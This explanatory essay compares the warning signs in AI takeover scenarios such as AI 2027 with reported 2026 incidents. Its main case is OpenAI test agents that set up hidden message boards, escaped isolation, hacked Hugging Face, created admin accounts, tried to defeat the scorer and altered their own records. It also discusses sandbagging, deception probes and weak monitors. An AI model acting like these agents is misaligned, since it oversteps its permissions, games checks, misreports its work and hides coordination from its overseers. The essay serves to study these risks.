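Tom Davidson, in the same exchange, answers that a takeover and the spread of physical defenses would both take years, so a six-month delay matters less than Kokotajlo thinks. He also suggests that OpenBrain's staff test the AI by asking it and human experts to each list the 50 most promising defensive projects. If the experts listed an excellent project that the AI had missed, the staff would have some reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo replies that people would never agree on what an omission meant, but concedes that things would be different if everyone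 at OpenBrain distrusted the AI. In the scenario, most of the leadership trusts it, so the test would probably settle little.

Even if rival AIs existed, they might not help people. Lukas Finnveden expects several misaligned AIs to join forces against humanity and share the gains, as they do in *AI 2027* and in Veld's variant. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't betray the others to people, who can offer legal contracts and have a record of keeping them. Finnveden thinks people are unlikely to offer enough. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* adds that defenders, unlike a hostile AI, have to obey the law. The AI might also need to win in only one area, such as hacking, to defeat all the defenses.

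Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be "a lot less... clean" than the scenario, perhaps a messy war instead of a sudden defeat. But surviving the first attack wouldn't be enough. A country such as France might keep its power grid safe from hackers and still have to beat an army of robots built by the American and Chinese economies. Buterin's objection therefore mainly weakens the final chapters, where the AI no longer needs people, and barely affects the earlier ones, where a company hands over its data centers. Kokotajlo and Buterin agree that defenders would have a better chance if AI progressed more slowly.

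### What governments could do

RAND, an American research organization, tested how officials might respond to an AI that controls physical machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents, which have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

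The players' decisions depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted a forceful response that would also deter it from moving against Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought the US could hardly do both. An escaped AI could therefore gain a lot from a few days of confusion, and the cooperation in Ånestrand's story depends on governments identifying the culprit correctly.

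Players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown, because it would need to know which systems were in use and have the cooperation of the companies that made them, including foreign companies. Some players thought machines would need built-in physical shutdown switches in case the attacker controlled the software.

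Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the AI had spread as far as it did by the second round. Smith and colleagues built this spread into the scenario, so the exercises can't show how likely it is. The exercises are better evidence about preparation, since participants with government experience found that they had no plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems.

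An AI that stayed in its data center would give officials less to react to. Agent-5 launches no open attack in 2027 or 2028, so it would not prompt an emergency meeting. Isolating a data center would work better against Agent-5 than against thousands of scattered copies, at least until Agent-5 had robots and allies elsewhere. But someone would have to order the isolation while the AI still appeared to be doing its job well.

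## The warning signs the scenarios predict, and what has been seen

An official would want evidence that something was wrong before cutting off a data center whose AI seems to be doing its job. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, six warning signs appear between January and November 2027, but each has an innocent explanation, and OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional AI developer, carries on. Only parts of this pattern had appeared by December 2026. The most serious incident of that year, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, involved a research model far less capable than the model of concern in the scenario.

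### The signs of early 2027

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. It could hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, though nobody knows how well it would do after a few weeks. Testers would see this sign in reality if a model completed the whole sequence without help. Success at single steps is weaker evidence, because a model that manages each of five steps 80% of the time completes all five only about a third of the time.

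The innocent explanation is that any model good at hacking and running software will come close to this ability, whatever its goals. *AI 2027* also points out that a model can have an ability without intending to use it. The sign is therefore a reason to improve security, but weak evidence about whether the model is misaligned.

A rogue deployment is one in which an AI model runs without its developer's permission or safeguards. In 2026, METR found that AI models could start small rogue deployments inside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta but would struggle to keep them hidden, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026).

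In April 2027, Agent-3 tells white lies and covers up its failures. It sometimes uses the same statistical tricks as human scientists to make dull results look exciting, and before its honesty training it even invents data. These incidents become rarer as training goes on, either because Agent-3 has become more honest or because it has become better at lying.

A fall in the number of incidents caught doesn't show whether a model has become more honest or its dishonesty has become harder to catch. Suppose graders catch 80 of a model's 100 dishonest answers in a test, and after more training they catch 20. The model may now give 25 dishonest answers, of which the graders still catch 80%, or it may still give 100, of which they catch 20%. To find out which, the developer would have to check some answers by a method that wasn't used in the training.

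### The signs of autumn 2027

In September, Agent-3 finds that when testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies do better on some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was trying to do the tasks badly and that the noise disrupted this effort.

Chance could also explain the improvement. If testers tried 200 tasks and noise made no real difference, about 10 tasks would still seem to improve at the usual 5% significance level. The sign would be convincing if the same tasks improved again with fresh noise and other tasks of similar difficulty did not. No developer is known to have reported such a result for a model it was using.

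That month's probe alarms about deception and takeover also have an innocent explanation, because Agent-4 has to think about these topics when it does alignment research. Alarms during other work are harder to explain away. But a probe may still be wrong, so the alarms would be stronger evidence if they came mostly in sessions where Agent-4 also did something dishonest.

80,000 Hours describes a real case from 2026 in which a Claude model cheated on a puzzle and then tried to remove the evidence, while Anthropic's tools for reading its internal activity showed signs of manipulation and concealment. Nothing suggests, though, that the model was thinking about takeover.

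OpenBrain's researchers are worried because the anomalies appeared together. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 5% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned, and each of two signs is five times as likely from a misaligned model as from a harmless one. One sign raises the chance to about 21%, and both raise it to about 57%. The 57% figure assumes that the signs have no shared cause other than misalignment. If some quirk of Agent-4's training explained both the noise result and the probe alarms, the second sign would add little evidence to the first.

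The leak of the researchers' memo in October has more effect than any test result. It leads to the Oversight Committee, subpoenas from Congress, and demands from foreign governments for a pause. But a memo shows only that some employees are worried, and they may have misread the evidence or lost an argument about company policy. A memo would count as this sign if it described tests on a particular model that others could repeat.

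The last sign comes in November, when Agent-2 does most of the monitoring of Agent-5. Using an older model as a monitor can be good practice if the developer trusts that model more, and OpenBrain's safety team wanted to go back to Agent-3 for that reason. It becomes a warning sign when the monitor can no longer understand the work it checks. A developer could measure this by planting known bad actions among ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor reports.

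### When the signs disappear

After the committee's vote, OpenBrain makes quick fixes, changing the model's written rules and retraining it a little. The warning signs go away, but only because Agent-4 has become more careful. By November the committee has long since decided that things are probably fine, and nothing bad has happened in the meantime. Agent-5 also supplies a fake safety tool that reports its thoughts as harmless, so people who suspect a trick sound like conspiracy theorists.

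The committee's mistake is to use the same warning signs both to guide the repair and to judge whether it worked. A company could retrain the model against half of the signs and save the other half for testing. Both halves should fade if the model had really improved, but the test half should persist if it had only learned to avoid the particular behavior that caused trouble. Even this might fail with a model as capable as Agent-4, which could work out what else the researchers were looking for.

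### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two main accounts are OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research.

OpenAI traces the behavior to May. On May 8, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through a shared service that supplies software packages and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By May 26, agents were using the service to get onto the internet, and at about that time an internal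 team noticed both the messages and the forbidden access.

On June 26, agents taking a hacking test gained administrator rights over the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the service to communicate, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents kept their rights for nine days. Then their heavy use crashed the service, and responders investigated, found the break-in and took the service offline.

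OpenAI closed the weakness, removed a login the agents had shared, and moved to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. The incident response leaders did not yet understand that agents had been organizing through a message board. Testing resumed on July 7.

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. On July 8 some of them set up a new message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13 about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

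The agents organized themselves, developing rules for claiming a job or telling others to stop, and one agent gave out hundreds of assignments. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face logins that had been exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next day the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. About 700 took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that were on the board some hours before it started.

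The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to connected systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on July 12, a large share of them suddenly stopped, including the most important organizers. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

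Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 agents gained administrator rights over some of the servers in OpenAI's own research environment, which set off an alarm. The alarm led OpenAI to connect this event to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, and it told the public on July 21. Its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

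### Why the agents did it

At first the agents' motive seemed to be passing the test. In late July, Fortune (2026) described them as looking for the answers, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's August report also treats the attack mainly as an attempt to find solutions.

Wijk and colleagues think instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their work would be scored, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and expected an automated scorer to read the records of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. There was no such scorer, and OpenAI wasn't checking the records, so an agent that just submitted its flag would have passed.

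This motive is more worrying than cheating on a single test because the agents were trying to defeat the check itself. Some also made their own records misrepresent what they had done, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious experiment.

Part of this has an innocent explanation. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified flaw can't produce the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also trained its models to be persistent and, in some settings, to work together. An agent trained this way, with days to spend on an impossible task, was likely to look for another way to get the flag.

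But many of the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and wrong. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined because they expected the results to be useful and tended to help other agents. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. They resembled the copies of Agent-4 in this way, although nobody had designed them as a group. At least one agent refused to join the attack.

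### How far outsiders could check

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them extremely long. They could not read them all, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, though the same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behavior was malicious. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have.

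*AI 2027* describes a weaker model checking a stronger one. In August 2026, one of the participants helped check the rest because the investigators had more to read than they had time for.

OpenAI also decided what they could investigate. The period ran from June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the records were from July 7 or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only the later dates. The scope excluded the message boards in May, the break-in to OpenAI's own servers on July 19, how the behavior arose in training, and how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI's account is therefore the only source for the events most relevant to a handover, in which AI systems gained rights over their developer's machines.

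The investigators still praised OpenAI for letting them in early and for sharing more records when they asked. But a reader in the same online discussion blamed OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, has. METR wants future investigations to go further and determine whether particular training runs caused the behavior and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That could take weeks or months.

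### What the attack resembles

The agents were easier to catch than Agent-4. They wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating, and in the reasoning that investigators saw about altering records, the agents always aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI still missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. About ten weeks passed between the first attempt to reach the internet in May and the alarm in July.

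OpenAI's repair in early July went wrong in a similar way to OpenBrain's. It removed the message board and the weakness the agents had used, but the agents were still ready to work together and get around restrictions. The board was back within a day of the restart. An official who inspected the package service on July 7 would have found nothing wrong.

OpenAI found that cheating became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. The rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases rose sharply. This worsening trend is the opposite of Agent-3's improving record and should be easier for a developer to notice, but OpenAI found it only when it searched old records after the attack. The company blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the findings.

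OpenAI argues that its public products are much safer. In early experiments, the research agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This result is reassuring for customers but less relevant to a handover, which would happen inside the company. OpenAI acknowledges that its research systems often lack the safeguards it gives customers.

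Of the fictional accounts, Shlegeris's 2022 story is closest to the events of June and July. Its AI takes administrator rights that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did over supporting services while pursuing test scores. The agents lost those rights, but the AI in the story keeps them.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra thinks the gap could close quickly. The attack felt to her more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects the best agents to be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months, by early 2027. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain's best model only a 5% chance of succeeding at something similar in April 2027.

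Cotra's personal view is that the hidden agents could go on to recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring. Meanwhile, the company would keep handing more of its work to the same models, until the group ran the company and the development of later AI. A commenter on her post doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description and suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks. That may be true of the agents in July, but an agent trying that hard could still start a rogue deployment if it needed more computing power for a task.

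Cotra also doubts that the next warning will be as clear. Later agents could hide their actions better if they were trying to fool people, and companies could cover up the problems. A year without such warnings after 2026 could mean that developers had fixed the behavior or that they had stopped seeing it.

### Other incidents and staff warnings

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a hacking test and gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's real systems. The company had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), so this happened in about one run in 47,000.

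Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organizations hadn't noticed the intrusions. The public knows about those two only because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. In another 2026 incident, an AI agent entered an Australian government portal. There have probably been more cases than the known ones, since small intrusions can go unnoticed.

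Staff have also raised alarms in 2026, through a letter and a resignation. NDTV reported in September that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit with a warning that AI could kill all humans. He probably meant it, since he left before his company shares had fully vested. But an insider's warning is much weaker evidence than OpenBrain's memo, which is based on tests of one model.

### What the scenarios missed and what stays hidden

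*AI 2027* expects few public accidents before its crisis. In its late 2025 chapter, Agent-1 tells serious lies only in rigged demonstrations, and extreme incidents no longer happen in ordinary use. The public first hears of a misaligned AI in October 2027, from a leak about a model that is already better at research than any human. But in July 2026, 15 months before that date, a much weaker real model attacked an outside company, which announced the attack. In Ånestrand's variant, weaker AIs do cause public trouble in 2026, but they copy themselves around the world, whereas the July agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout.

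Early accidents could make a later handover safer or more dangerous. OpenAI paused some of its work and rebuilt its defenses, which OpenBrain had no reason to do before Agent-4. But if every incident ends with a short pause and a technical fix, managers may start to treat the next one as routine.

The most important signs of a handover would not show up as incidents. An outsider can't see which accounts at a developer belong to AI systems, what those accounts may change, who divides up the chips, who may overrule an AI that runs security, or whether staff have ever practiced doing so. The public knows that on-call staff could have stopped the ExploitGym run on June 27, and chose not to, only because OpenAI published a report after the attack. Even OpenAI didn't know which administrator accounts its models had created until it found them.

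The table compares the signs with the record to December 2026.

| Sign | Date in the scenario | Seen by December 2026? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model could survive alone outside the company | January 2027 | Partly: models could start small rogue deployments inside companies | 80,000 Hours |
| Dishonesty becomes rarer or better hidden | April 2027 | No: cheating grew during training, and agents reasoned about it openly | OpenAI |
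| Results improve when testers add noise | September 2027 | No known public case | None |
| Probes show thoughts of takeover | September 2027 | Partly: signs of concealment during cheating, but not of takeover | 80,000 Hours |
| A staff memo, then a leak | September to October 2027 | Partly: a staff letter and a resignation | NDTV, for the resignation |
| Older AIs monitor newer ones | November 2027 | Partly: a model that took part in the attack helped investigate it | Wijk and colleagues |
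| Quick fixes make the signs vanish | After the October 2027 vote | Yes, briefly, in July 2026 | OpenAI |
| AI takes administrator rights | Undated, in Shlegeris's story | Yes, over supporting services at OpenAI | OpenAI |
| A weaker model attacks outsiders in public | Not in *AI 2027* | Yes, in July 2026 | Wijk and colleagues |
| AI runs the developer's security, and few people can overrule it | September 2027 | Outsiders can't tell | None |
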